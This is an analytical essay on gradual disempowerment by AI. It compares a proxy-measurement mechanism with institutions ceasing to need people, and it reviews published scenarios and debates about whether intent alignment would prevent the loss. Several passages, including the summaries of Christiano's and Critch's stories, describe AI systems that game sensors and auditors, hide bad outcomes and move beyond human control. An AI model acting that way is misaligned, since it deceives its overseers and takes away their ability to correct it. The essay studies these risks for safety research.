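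Surveys of firms' use of AI are easier to find but harder to interpret. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and a florist who asked a chatbot for a slogan would give the same answer as an insurer that had automated its claims department. Such surveys measure how fast AI is spreading, but not how many people firms could do without.

Falling employment among young workers may be an earlier signal, because a firm can stop hiring juniors long before it dismisses anyone. In 2025, economists at Stanford led by Erik Brynjolfsson used payroll records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. They compared workers within the same firms, which rules out causes that affect a whole firm equally, such as a drop in sales. Other causes remain possible, for instance that firms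 had hired too many young programmers during the pandemic. A shortage of junior jobs also doesn't mean that employers need their experienced staff any less.

The most direct measure of how much a state depends on its people is where its revenue comes from. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, mostly from wages, while corporate income tax supplied about a tenth. By this measure, the federal government still depends heavily on people who work.

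## Can either mechanism operate without the other?

Measures can mislead even while a government still needs people. The New York police officers who downgraded offences under CompStat worked for a city that needed its residents as workers, taxpayers and voters. The opposite case, a state that measures everything well and needs nobody, has never existed, but the example of the city that hands its clinics to AI can show what it might be like.

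### Four versions of one city

The city's measures may be good or bad, and the city may or may not need its residents.

| City | What residents lose | Who can object, and with what leverage | What an observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good measures, needs residents | Little, and not for long | Anyone, with strikes, taxes and votes | Complaints, then changes |
| Bad measures, needs residents | Health first, then influence | The few who notice, with strikes, taxes and votes | Record waiting times, but worse health in any independent survey |
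| Good measures, doesn't need residents | Influence first, then perhaps health | Anyone, with votes and appeals to conscience | Accurate health figures, and a shrinking share of revenue from wages |
| Bad measures, doesn't need residents | Health and influence together | The few who notice, with votes and appeals to conscience | Record waiting times and hardly any complaints |

Clinics still make mistakes even in a city that measures well and needs its residents. An AI system may wrongly send a heart patient home, but the council hears about it within weeks, and nurses can threaten a walkout that would close the clinics. This protects only residents who can withhold something the city needs.

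If the measures are bad but the city needs its residents, a doctor who sees her patients getting sicker has to convince neighbours who have read about record-low waiting times. Once she has evidence, the council has good reason to act. Until then, residents lose influence without losing any rights. Those who re-elect the council because of the waiting times cast votes that count, but they support a policy they would reject if they knew its effects.

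If the measures are good but the city doesn't need its residents, kind officials may keep the clinics open for decades. Residents stay healthy, but they have already lost influence because the clinics now depend on the officials' goodwill. Health data alone would not show this loss, which becomes visible only when officials and residents disagree, for example over a plan to sell the land.

When both mechanisms operate in a city, residents complain less because they have learned that nothing comes of it, and the drop in complaints makes the city's figures look even better. The city then needs both an honest survey of residents' health and an enforceable veto over closures, because neither remedy works alone.

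### Two questions that tell the mechanisms apart

To find out which mechanism caused a harm, we can change one condition at a time and consider whether the harm would still have happened. To test for the measurement gap, we suppose that everyone had known accurately how people were faring and could have scored the AI systems on that. To test for the end of dependence on people, we suppose that institutions had still needed people, and that people could have withheld what the institutions needed.

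If accurate measurement would have prevented the harm but renewed dependence on people would not, the measurement mechanism caused it. If only renewed dependence would have prevented it, the dependence mechanism caused it. If either change would have been enough, the harm required both mechanisms. If preventing the harm would have taken both changes, either mechanism could have caused it alone. If the harm would have happened even with both changes, it had another cause, such as the power-seeking AI that Mau thought lock-in requires.

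The test needs two limits. The first is that the measurement question should cover only how people are faring at the time, not forecasts. Suppose residents had received a perfect forecast, ten years in advance, that the city would stop needing them. They could have passed a law protecting the clinics while a strike would still do damage. If such forecasts counted as measurement, almost every disaster would be a measurement failure, because people usually avoid a disaster they can see coming.

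The other limit is that accurate measurement helps whoever sets the target get what they want, which may not be what residents want. A council that wants to close its clinics can use perfect health data to choose the closures that will cause the least protest.

### Where the original texts mix the mechanisms

Each of the two texts that set out these mechanisms contains a passage that fits the other mechanism. Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* that human reasoning will become weaker compared with reasoning that trial and error has improved. This could mean that people lose because their goals are hard to measure. For example, the trustees of one charity might debate what would really help the poor and lose all the donations to a charity that tests a million appeals, because nobody can score the debate.

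But it could also mean that machines reason better about everything, including what would really help the poor. The trustees would then hand over the debate because AI does it better, even if every goal were easy to measure. Nobody would need the trustees' thinking any more, which is the dependence mechanism.

Most of Part I supports the first reading. Its investors still own companies, and with accurate reports they could replace the advisers who mislead them. The exception is the claim that countries which slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. If automated countries grow faster and fight better, a country that keeps human deliberation may lose its position even if its citizens can see exactly what they would give up by automating. Competition has the same role in the account by Kulveit and colleagues.

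The fourth of the six claims in "Gradual Disempowerment" is that where societal systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. This can happen while institutions need people as much as ever. A company that sells addictive games, for example, needs its players. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about culture, warning that AI could produce ideas that are both appealing and deeply harmful even if it optimized only for human engagement. People would still be the audience, and the harm would come from engagement being a poor proxy for what is good for them.

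The fourth claim also covers conflicts of interest that have little to do with proxies. Tobacco companies wanted profit and measured it precisely. Smokers lacked accurate information, and having it would have saved many of them even if the companies' goals had stayed the same. Whether a harm like this counts as a measurement failure depends on whether the term covers gaps in the victims' knowledge or only gaps in the companies' knowledge.

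Kulveit and colleagues write that societies can drift even while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals." This claim is similarly ambiguous. If the specification is a waiting-time target, the drift may arise because the target is an imperfect proxy. If it captures exactly what each owner wants, the drift must have another cause, such as owners no longer needing other people.

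A recommender system that makes its users miserable is evidence for the fourth claim, but not for the third, on which the dependence mechanism rests. Oil states may bear on the third claim, but they don't bear on whether AI will exploit proxies.

### Four published stories

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) comes close to a pure failure of measurement. AI systems take over factories, shipping, investment and much of defence, and many people enjoy the results. Developers train the systems to produce outcomes that look good afterwards. When a scandal exposes a trick the systems used, developers add better sensors and more AI auditors, after which only subtler tricks work. Eventually the systems keep their scores high by controlling what the sensors and records show, and people can no longer stop them. Christiano wrote that society handles AI more competently in this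 story than he expected.

Accurate measurement would have prevented this outcome, because the systems succeed only by making bad results look good. Needing people's labor again might also have helped, because workers on the factory floor would have seen some of what the sensors missed, not because they would have had more bargaining power. So even this scenario depends partly on people having left the places where they could check.

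The production web scenario in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) combines the mechanisms more evenly. Software that recommends profitable decisions spreads through companies until it replaces their managers and then their workers. Companies that hold back fall behind. The automated companies in construction, materials, energy and manufacturing trade mostly with one another and eventually need nothing from anyone else. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators who judge companies by prices find no harm to prosecute. Even board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people are certain that something is wrong, they can't stop the companies, which then use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

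Better measurement could have helped early in the story but not later. Early on, accurate information about what the companies were doing to people would have given boards and regulators a reason to step in while they still had the power to do so. Later, people have that information but can't use it to stop the companies. If the companies had come to need people again, the ending would have been prevented, because people could have cut off the supplies or customers the companies relied on. Critch and Stuart Russell retold the story in *TASRA* (2023), and the passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote from it emphasizes the end of dependence. By then the companies have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being."

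Measurement hardly matters in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines because each change raises profits. Banks that lend only to increase their own value then replace the shareholders, and automated freight companies replace the customers. The company still makes good batteries and reports its profits correctly, but nothing it does serves a person any more.

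A renewed need for workers or customers would have changed this, but better figures would not have, since nobody in the story is mistaken about anything. Human owners could also have kept the company serving someone, which is why the story has to remove them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the essay for the possibility that some AI systems may in effect own themselves.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, expects most people to lose out even if humans remain the owners and rulers. Drago and Laine extend the argument about oil states to AI. Governments and companies that earn their income from AI lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, because educating or employing them no longer pays. The people in charge already know this, so accurate measurement would not change their incentives. The curse would end if they needed ordinary people again, and Drago and Laine's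 recommendations include AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

Only the last two stories count as nearly pure cases of the dependence mechanism, and both are thought experiments. The pure cases of the measurement mechanism that have happened, such as manipulated crime figures, were reversible.

### Two directions of dependence

Discussions of AI often use "dependence" to mean either that people can't get food or medicine or do their work without AI, or that institutions can't function without human work, thought or cooperation. The dependence mechanism begins when institutions no longer depend on people, whether or not people depend on AI.

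In the last part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano doubts that people could survive a cascade of failures without a large and costly effort to reduce their dependence on brittle machines. On AXRP, he named two obstacles to undoing mass delegation, a lack of other options and resistance from the system itself. Both could also arise while institutions still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may be able to take part in some areas of culture only through AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

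In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list enfeeblement and mass unemployment as separate problems. Enfeeblement is when people come to rely on AI for mental tasks they used to do themselves, while the loss of people's economic relevance is discussed under mass unemployment.

Either mechanism can operate without the other. A hospital's radiologists may forget how to read a scan without AI while the hospital still needs them to examine patients and take responsibility. In a village that grows its own food beside an automated mine, people may not use AI, and the mine's owners and the state may not need them. The villagers lose their say over the river and the road, but they can still feed themselves as long as the mine doesn't take over their land.

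Both relations affect people's bargaining power. In the hypothetical state from the discussion of taxes, citizens without effective votes kept their services only while s × w was greater than c, where s is the share of revenue that comes from citizens' work, w is the fraction of that revenue they can withhold, and c is the share of revenue that the services cost. The dependence mechanism lowers s. People's reliance on AI can lower w, because a long strike becomes impossible if the state can shut off the systems that deliver the strikers' food.

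With s at 0.6, w at 0.5 and c at 0.2, citizens could withhold 30 per cent of revenue, and the services survived. If reliance on AI reduces w to 0.3, they can withhold only 18 per cent, which is less than c, so the services end. Citizens' work still supplies 60 per cent of revenue, so a statistic such as labour's share of income would show no change.

### How each mechanism strengthens the other

People who work inside an institution often discover that a measure is wrong. Suppose each nurse at a clinic has a one-in-ten chance each year of noticing that patients are sicker even though waits are shorter, and convincing the council. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one nurse succeeds in a given year is 88 per cent with 20 nurses, 41 per cent with five and 10 per cent with one. By automating the clinic, the city also loses its best chance of learning that the target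 is failing.

Measured output, in turn, favours automation. Suppose a nurse costs a city 50 and an AI system that handles the same number of appointments costs 10, so the city's accounts show a saving of 40 from replacing her. If the nurse also spots illnesses that patients didn't mention, which is worth 60 to them, replacing her makes the city worse off by 20. The accounts leave out the 60, so the city dismisses a nurse it still needs.

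Depending on people also provides a crude measure of how they are doing. A city that lives on its residents' taxes will eventually notice if its clinics make them ill, because sick people earn less and pay less tax. The council may not know why revenue has fallen, but it will want to find out. Once AI companies pay the taxes, residents can get sicker without affecting the budget. A council with poor measures can therefore get by only as long as it needs its residents.

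Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which the shortage of people able to check AI's work limits how much real value AI can produce. For every task, they compare the cost of having an AI system do it with the cost of having a person verify the result.

In the simplified version of the model, tasks run from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate. Automating task i costs i/K, where K combines computing power and accumulated knowledge. Verifying it costs w × t(i)/S, where w is a skilled worker's wage, t(i) is the time before the true result becomes clear, and S is the stock of human experience. A programmer may learn of an error within milliseconds, while an investor in young companies may wait years. A larger S makes verification cheaper because experienced people can judge sooner how something will turn out.

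Firms automate a task if this costs less than w, and they can afford to verify it if this costs less than a budget B. There are thus four zones:

- In the safe industrial zone, a task is cheap to automate and affordable to verify.
- In the runaway risk zone, it is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.
- In the human artisan zone, it is expensive to automate but people can verify it.
- In the pure tacit zone, it is neither cheap to automate nor affordable to verify.

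Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. This gap shows how much room AI has to exploit a bad proxy without anyone noticing, whereas the measurement gap is the difference between the proxy and what people care about.

The measurement gap grows as more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and as people who no longer do those tasks stop gaining experience from them. Catalini and colleagues call this second effect the missing junior loop. Each year, the stock of experience, S, grows by the time people spend on work that AI could in principle do, plus the time they spend on practice, and shrinks by a fraction d. In the long run, S settles at the total time spent on that work and practice, divided by d.

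The following figures come from a hypothetical economy that follows these formulas. The wage and the verification budget are both 1, t(i) is 10i, and d is 0.1. People start by spending 60 per cent of their time on measurable work, and this share falls in proportion as AI takes over tasks. They spend another 30 per cent on oversight throughout.

| Tasks AI does cheaply | Long-run experience (S) | Tasks people can afford to verify | Tasks automated but not verified |
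|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 60% | 0% |
| 40% | 3.6 | 36% | 4% |
| 60% | 2.4 | 24% | 36% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 12% | 68% |
| 80%, with 30% of time spent on practice | 4.2 | 42% | 38% |

If people had kept their original experience when AI reached 80 per cent of tasks, they could still have verified 60 per cent, leaving a gap of 20 points. The other 48 points of the gap come from the loss of work through which people used to learn. In this example, removing people from production therefore widens the gap more than the growth of AI itself does.

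Practice on simulated cases can restore some experience, but not enough. Verifying every automated task would require an S of 8, and people would have to spend 68 per cent of their time practising. Oversight and their remaining work would bring the total to 110 per cent. If better monitoring tools halved the time it takes for results to become clear, spending 28 per cent of their time on practice would be enough.

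Unverified AI then drifts away from what people intend. In the model, alignment is a number between 0 and 1 that settles at T/(T + ηG), where T is the time people spend on oversight, G is the measurability gap if it is positive, and η is the speed of drift. With η at 1, alignment in the example is about 0.88 when AI does 40 per cent of tasks and 0.31 when it does 80 per cent. The harm is proportional to the amount of AI labour, the share of it that nobody verifies, and how far the AI is from perfect alignment. It uses up resources that would otherwise go to consumption or investment. One example is a teaching system that earns high satisfaction scores by giving pupils the answers.

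On the measurement question, this harm is a measurement failure. If people could afford to verify everything, no AI labour would go unverified and the harm would be zero, however few workers produced the goods. On the need question, the economy in the model never stops needing people, because output requires both measurable work, which AI can do, and non-measurable work, which only people can do. Under the formula that Catalini and colleagues use, with competitive wages, non-measurable work would receive a fixed share of income no matter how much AI there was. They explicitly reject Restrepo's conclusion that people won't be missed.

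People are still at risk, because no single firm has to pay for the checks that the economy needs. A firm skips verification if its own expected loss from a failure is smaller than the cost of checking, and everyone else bears the rest of the loss. Even if people are useful to the economy, they have little leverage if firms can profit without them.

One part of the model, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse, does lead towards the end of dependence on people. When a nurse corrects an AI system's judgement, she produces an example the system can learn from, and the next version needs her less. An expert could refuse, but others with similar knowledge would take the job. Repairing a bad measure can therefore remove the need for the person who repaired it, and a city that closed its measurement gap completely this way might then no longer need its nurses.

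Using AI to verify AI lowers the measured cost of checking, but a verifier trained on the same data as the system it checks may share its blind spots. Catalini and colleagues model this risk by multiplying the speed of drift by a large factor, which they assume rather than estimate.

They cite some evidence for the missing junior loop. Brynjolfsson's team found that the fall in employment among young workers was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly did the work instead of assisting with it. A 2019 study by Matthew Beane found that trainee surgeons got less practice in robotic operations, and that some had to learn unofficially. Neither result shows that a profession has lost its ability to detect errors, a loss that would take much longer to appear.

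The model also treats each task as either affordable to verify or not, which leaves out random checks, such as a city checking one appointment in a hundred. It takes the wage, the verification budget and the growth of computing power as given. The conclusion that automation can weaken oversight seems sound for work that people learn by doing, but we cannot use the model to estimate how quickly this would happen.

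### When attention is the proxy

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, also connects the two mechanisms, but starts with politics. Sahoo argues that AI systems that select and amplify news will make emotional, short-term crises seem more urgent than slow, structural problems. Governments will then fund whatever gets attention. Repeated crises will weaken the institutions that plan ahead, and their experts will leave. Human deliberation will start to seem too slow, so officials will delegate more to AI, and the values built into those systems will persist after people's values have changed.

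In Sahoo's account, public attention is a proxy for what matters. Accurate knowledge within government would not be enough to correct it, because Sahoo supposes that officials may know that preventing an economic collapse matters more than managing a visible crisis, and respond to attention anyway. But they do so because they still need something from the public, such as votes. A government that no longer needed people could ignore their outrage. The first stage of the account therefore assumes the dependence that the later stages remove, and it isn't clear what would keep the process going after that.

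In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to contest decisions reached the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years if people had formal ways to challenge decisions and governments guaranteed some attention to high-impact problems. Those numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, since no government has gone through this process. The countermeasures only delayed the decline because procedures for challenging AI need knowledgeable people to use them, and fewer such people remain as the decline continues.

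Sahoo therefore proposes protected budgets for long-term institutions and a rule that people must deliberate on some important decisions even when AI is faster. Catalini and colleagues suggest making firms liable for the failures of their AI systems, which would make them willing to spend more on verification. These measures could counter both mechanisms, because someone has to look for errors and institutions have to employ people who can find them. These jobs would last only as long as the rules did, and firms that could pass an audit with AI verifiers would have a reason to lobby to replace the human ones.

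## Would AI systems that do what their users want prevent the loss?

Protected budgets and liability rules assume that AI systems cannot simply be trusted. But if developers solved intent alignment, every system would try to do what its user or operator wants. Whether people would still lose influence would then depend on who the users are and what they want, since a user can be a patient, a company or a ministry.

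### Two measurement gaps

Suppose a private company runs the city's clinics and wants to maximize its profit over ten years. It tells its AI system to raise next quarter's earnings, and the system can choose among three plans, scored here in arbitrary units.

| Plan | Next quarter's earnings | Company's ten-year profit | Patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip tests and report them as done | 10 | −5 | −8 |
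| Turn away patients with complicated illnesses | 8 | 9 | −4 |
| Treat everyone thoroughly | 5 | 6 | 8 |

An AI system that pursues a health company's quarterly figure skips tests, and the company regrets it when this causes a scandal. An intent-aligned system that understands what the company wants turns away complicated patients, even though those patients would choose thorough treatment.

There are therefore two measurement gaps. The first is between the user and the AI system, which pursues a stand-in for what its user wants. The second is between society and the user, because the company's profit is a stand-in for the good that its clinics do. Intent alignment closes the first gap but not the second. Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes both. Advisers who trick investors into thinking they have changed the world are failing their users, while a company that profits by manipulating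 customers may be giving its owners exactly what they want.

Closing the gap between the user and the system makes the gap between the user and the people affected by the user's choices easier to manage. If the city fines the company 4 units for turning patients away, the profit from doing so falls to 5, which is less than the company would make by treating everyone. An intent-aligned system will then treat everyone, because the company cares about ten-year profit, while a system that pursues quarterly earnings might ignore a fine that arrives next year. But repealing the fine would be worth 3 units to the company, and an intent-aligned system would also help it lobby for repeal. The fine will last only if residents have enough power over the city and the city has enough power over the company.

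### The case that alignment is enough

Kulveit and colleagues claim that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, because each system can follow its instructions while the systems together drift away from human interests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025). He expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power even if AI is aligned to a given user and developer, and he thinks humanity is unlikely to survive this for long.

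When Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper online in early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that the scenario was plausible if developers solved "single-single alignment," in which one system reliably serves one person or organisation, at little extra cost (known as the alignment tax). He expected shareholders, board members and politicians to ask their AI systems whether a proposed arrangement would make them lose control, and to reject it if so. This would require only that they want to keep their own power.

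His argument relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that people with equally capable aligned AI can copy any good strategy an unaligned AI has for gaining long-term influence, and so keep roughly the share of influence they started with. Christiano noted that people also want to spend money on things other than gaining influence. Suppose an unaligned AI owns 1 per cent of the world's resources and devotes all of it to gaining future influence, while people own 99 per cent and devote a tenth of it. The AI then accounts for about 9 per cent of the resources devoted to future influence (1 / 10.9).

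Christiano considered this a one-time loss, because the resources people save can grow as fast as the AI's. In the earlier example of automated companies, people's share kept falling because they spent some of their returns every year. The optimistic case therefore depends on people saving as well as having good advice.

Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he described as very rough notes. He argued that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, their numbers can grow until wages barely cover their computing costs, and governments can tax the rest.

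Kulveit replied to Davidson that their disagreement depends partly on what "alignment" means. If it means doing what the developer wants and approves, and resolving conflicts among those wants tolerably well, Kulveit thinks people could still lose control. If it means doing what humanity would want after learning more and thinking harder, he agrees that alignment would be enough. Davidson answered that he was much less worried even under the weaker definition, so they also disagree about what would happen.

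Duvenaud conceded to Greenblatt that aligning systems with their designers' intentions might be enough to prevent the loss. He thought the main question was how hard it would be for people to coordinate, and feared they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open."

### Whether enough people would have aligned AI

Competition could discourage people from using aligned systems even if developers knew how to build them. David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagined two competing teams, each made up of people and AI systems. Only the more powerful team survives the week. The people in team A ask their AI for as much power as possible, while the people in team B ask for as much as possible provided that they stay in charge. Krueger expected team A to survive but its people to lose control.

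Greenblatt replied that team B's AI could pursue power in the same way and still let its people decide how to use it, so if alignment is solved, team B gives up almost nothing. He also considered two AI companies that have not yet solved alignment, where company B's lead over company A is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three. If B spends an extra month on alignment, it wins only if its lead was more than a month, a 2 in 6 chance. If that work succeeds half the time, B has a 1 in 6 chance of winning with an aligned system, compared with a 1 in 2 chance of winning if it had not delayed.

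That is a large setback for B, but it happens only once, and the two men disagreed about whether such setbacks would continue. Suppose two groups start with equal resources that grow by 10 per cent a year. If one group gives up a tenth of its resources at the start, its share of the combined total stays at 47 per cent. If its precautions slow its growth to 9 per cent a year, its share is 29 per cent after a century and still falling.

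Krueger expected continuing costs because confirming that a system is aligned may remain expensive, and people who skip the checks will get ahead. Catalini and colleagues' 2026 model supports part of this, since its firms skip verification whenever their own expected loss is smaller than the cost of checking. But the model doesn't estimate how expensive the checks will be, so it can't show whether Krueger or Greenblatt is right.

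People with a good adviser can also lack access to what it recommends. Another reply to Davidson pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which were then private companies. Such restrictions apply to AI systems at least as much as to people, so they would not by themselves move wealth from people to machines. Davidson thought they would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest.

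### Whether the systems would give unwelcome advice

An assistant often has both a user and an operator, such as the company that deploys it, and the two may want different things. An assistant that puts the operator's wishes first can be perfectly intent-aligned and still withhold a warning from its user. Kulveit joked about a helpful AI that tells someone he is losing influence and needs to reform the government. The AI then says it can't tell him how, because government-aligned AI systems are monitoring it, and offers to help with his mental health instead.

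Some people would not ask for the warning. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom," under which an AI that merely satisfies people's preferences can't give them wisdom they lack. Hugo Chávez, as president of Venezuela, could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, but he either didn't ask or didn't listen. Byrnes thinks an AI assistant would not have helped much when American officials blocked some COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. He expects that the officials would have asked it about standard procedure or how to avoid embarrassment, not whether the policy made sense.

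Developers could build assistants that give more weight to what a user would want on reflection than to what he wants now. Byrnes saw a problem with this too, since such a system would change its users by design, and its developers would decide what counts as wisdom. Kulveit doubted that the result would be safe, because people's values conflict and he thought a process that extrapolates from them could lead to almost any outcome.

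Greenblatt expects at least some powerful people to ask for advice before the organisations they run have deluded them. If he is right, some people keep control. But a board member who asks how to protect her own position does not help employees who never ask, or whose assistants work for her.

The market might not supply honest advisers either. Davidson tried to construct a scenario where everyone loses influence even though alignment is solved. In it, companies know how to make truthful AI, but customers prefer flattery, so the companies sell flattering systems and convince themselves that these are honest. Eventually even their own staff have no truthful AI to consult. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely, because AI has to be accurate where people can check it, that accuracy may carry over to other subjects, and employees have strong reasons to want the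 truth.

The findings of Sharma and colleagues give some support to both sides. Users' approval of potentially disempowering conversations suggests demand for bad advice, but the preference model did not favor those conversations, so developers can build systems that resist what users reward. The study did not test whether developers will keep doing so when it loses them customers.

### Whether people could act together

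People may each get honest advice and still be unable to prevent the loss alone. In the earlier ten-town example, an aligned adviser would tell each mayor that her town gains 2 units by continuing to steer difficult patients elsewhere, whatever the others do. It would also tell her that if all ten agreed to stop, her town would get 0 instead of −7. She could therefore pay up to 7 units for inspections and penalties to enforce the agreement without leaving her town worse off. If AI makes inspections cheap, the towns can reach the better outcome.

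The towns might not need formal penalties if they face the same choice every year. A mayor who breaks the agreement gains 2 this year, but if the others respond by abandoning it for good, her town loses 7 in every later year. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile if she values next year's outcome at least 2/9 as much as this year's. Davidson made a similar argument about the leaders of powerful countries and AI companies. There are few of them, they will probably deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI would warn them about what was coming.

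A repeated game helps only if cheating is visible and nobody can win outright. In an arms race, a country that secretly gains a decisive lead need not fear retaliation later. Davidson himself noted that one country's AI may need access to all of another's training data and code to verify that the other's AI will keep a promise. The other country might refuse for fear of espionage. Krueger added that there may be no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation, so the parties can fail to agree even when all of them would benefit.

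Duvenaud thinks the crucial question is whether collective action becomes easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. He imagines local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a settlement, but they might also race to make threats they can't take back. Governments with weaker diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because they suspect they would eventually lose their power under it.

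Better advisers help people sabotage as well as bargain, so we can't assume that they make agreement more likely. Byrnes observed that it also matters how many people take the advice. If half the decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty to stop a race and the other half refuse, the race goes on. Greenblatt's self-interested shareholders could protect their own assets without a treaty, but they could not stop an arms race that way.

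### Whether they would still have enough power

Advice from an AI is more useful while people can still withhold something others need. In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud attributed liberal democracy to competition between countries, not moral progress. He therefore expects the pressure to treat people well to disappear once AI does the producing and fighting. An adviser that detects the change after wages have collapsed can explain the problem accurately, but its user can no longer go on strike.

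Greenblatt and Davidson expect ownership to replace work as a source of power. Someone replying to Davidson pointed out that wages also protect people against theft, because a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Davidson asked why property would depend on the state more than it does now, since the state already enforces it. Part of the answer is that people would have more at stake in each decision about property, because a government that seized their shares would be taking their whole livelihood.

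Duvenaud compared people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city and have loyal, clever human representatives. The representatives can't create wealth as quickly as people with no monkeys to look after, so they become a small interest group. Companies bid for the forest and the government taxes it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell and then go broke paying rent. The analogy assumes that the monkeys don't own the city. If people own the AI companies, as Greenblatt and Davidson expect, they also own the profits.

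Greenblatt also thought it would be cheap to keep people alive, since feeding everyone costs around 1 per cent of the world's GDP. A critic answered that people want to live as comfortably as they do now, which costs far more, and that competition among companies could push them out of their jobs. In the critic's example, a company could pay for either one person and five AI workers or ten AI workers with the same monthly budget, and an investor would choose the ten. Greenblatt did not deny that everyone might lose their jobs. He claimed that some people would keep control and could support the rest cheaply, and he acknowledged that a typical person should not find this reassuring.

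### Power held by a few, or by no one

The optimistic case can fail in ways that leave very different people in charge.

| What goes wrong | Who still directs the AI systems |
|---|---|
| Only a few people have aligned AI | Those few |
| Assistants may not give advice that harms their operators | The operators |
| Most people have lost their leverage, but owners and officials have not | The owners and officials |
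| Leaders can't stop competing with one another | Possibly no one |
| AI systems serve institutions, not the people who lead them | No one |
| AI systems own property and keep their earnings | Fewer and fewer people |

A few people rule if aligned systems work but most people lack them, or if most people no longer have any leverage. In both cases the systems still obey someone, so everyone loses control only if something also goes wrong for the powerful.

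Davidson could not see why the people at the top of the most powerful countries and companies would lose power without misalignment. There are perhaps dozens of them, and he argued that truthful AI would warn them that they were about to lose everything. He guessed that all humans losing power despite aligned AI was ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is one person's guess after a couple of days' work, but neither Kulveit nor Krueger described in detail how the people at the top would lose power.

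Kulveit rejects the idea that a few dozen people would be in control. He thinks leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and that AI systems would serve the institutions too. For example, the British tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say over it. Kulveit argues that a government's AI systems must serve either the state or particular people. If they serve the state, officials will merely approve what the systems propose. If they serve a president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

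Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. A commenter objected to the example of the monarchy, because British kings did not lose power gradually and quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power knowing what had happened to them. On this reading, the history looks more like a takeover than gradual disempowerment.

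Leaders might also give up control willingly. Krueger suggested that some would accept being rich and powerful for a century and letting their AI take over afterwards. Competitors would then feel pressure to do the same. Some people might also come to believe that AI systems deserve to inherit the world. An intent-aligned system would carry out these wishes, so alignment doesn't protect against people who want to hand over control, though it does let them ask the system about the consequences first.

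Legal rights for AI could have a similar effect without any single decision to hand over power. Another critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* expected people to keep control as long as AI systems did not lie egregiously, AI systems could not own property on a large scale, and nobody thought a potentially humanity-destroying war was a good idea. One of the paper's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of these conditions failed completely, but he expected the limit on AI rights to fail first. If it did, wealth could move out of human ownership even while every remaining human owner had an honest, obedient AI adviser.

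## Does each mechanism count as misalignment, misuse or structural risk?

If wealth passed out of human ownership while every owner had an honest AI adviser, no AI would have disobeyed and perhaps no one would have committed a crime. Whether the loss counts as misalignment, misuse or structural risk depends on the criterion used, and researchers have proposed several. The label matters because it usually determines whose job it is to prevent the harm.

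### How the schemes sort risks

Some schemes classify harms by what would have to change to prevent them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add structural risk to two older categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse means people use AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious. An accident means a system behaves in unintended ways. In both cases, changing one agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, could greatly reduce the risk. A risk is structural if changing any one agent would leave it about as high as before. Their example is the outbreak of the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as intended and nobody misused them, but they may have helped the war to spread.

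Shah and colleagues also ask which actor, if any, has bad intentions, because this determines which safeguards work. In misuse, a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs whose harm the system did not foresee. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs repair. A harm is structural if no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented it.

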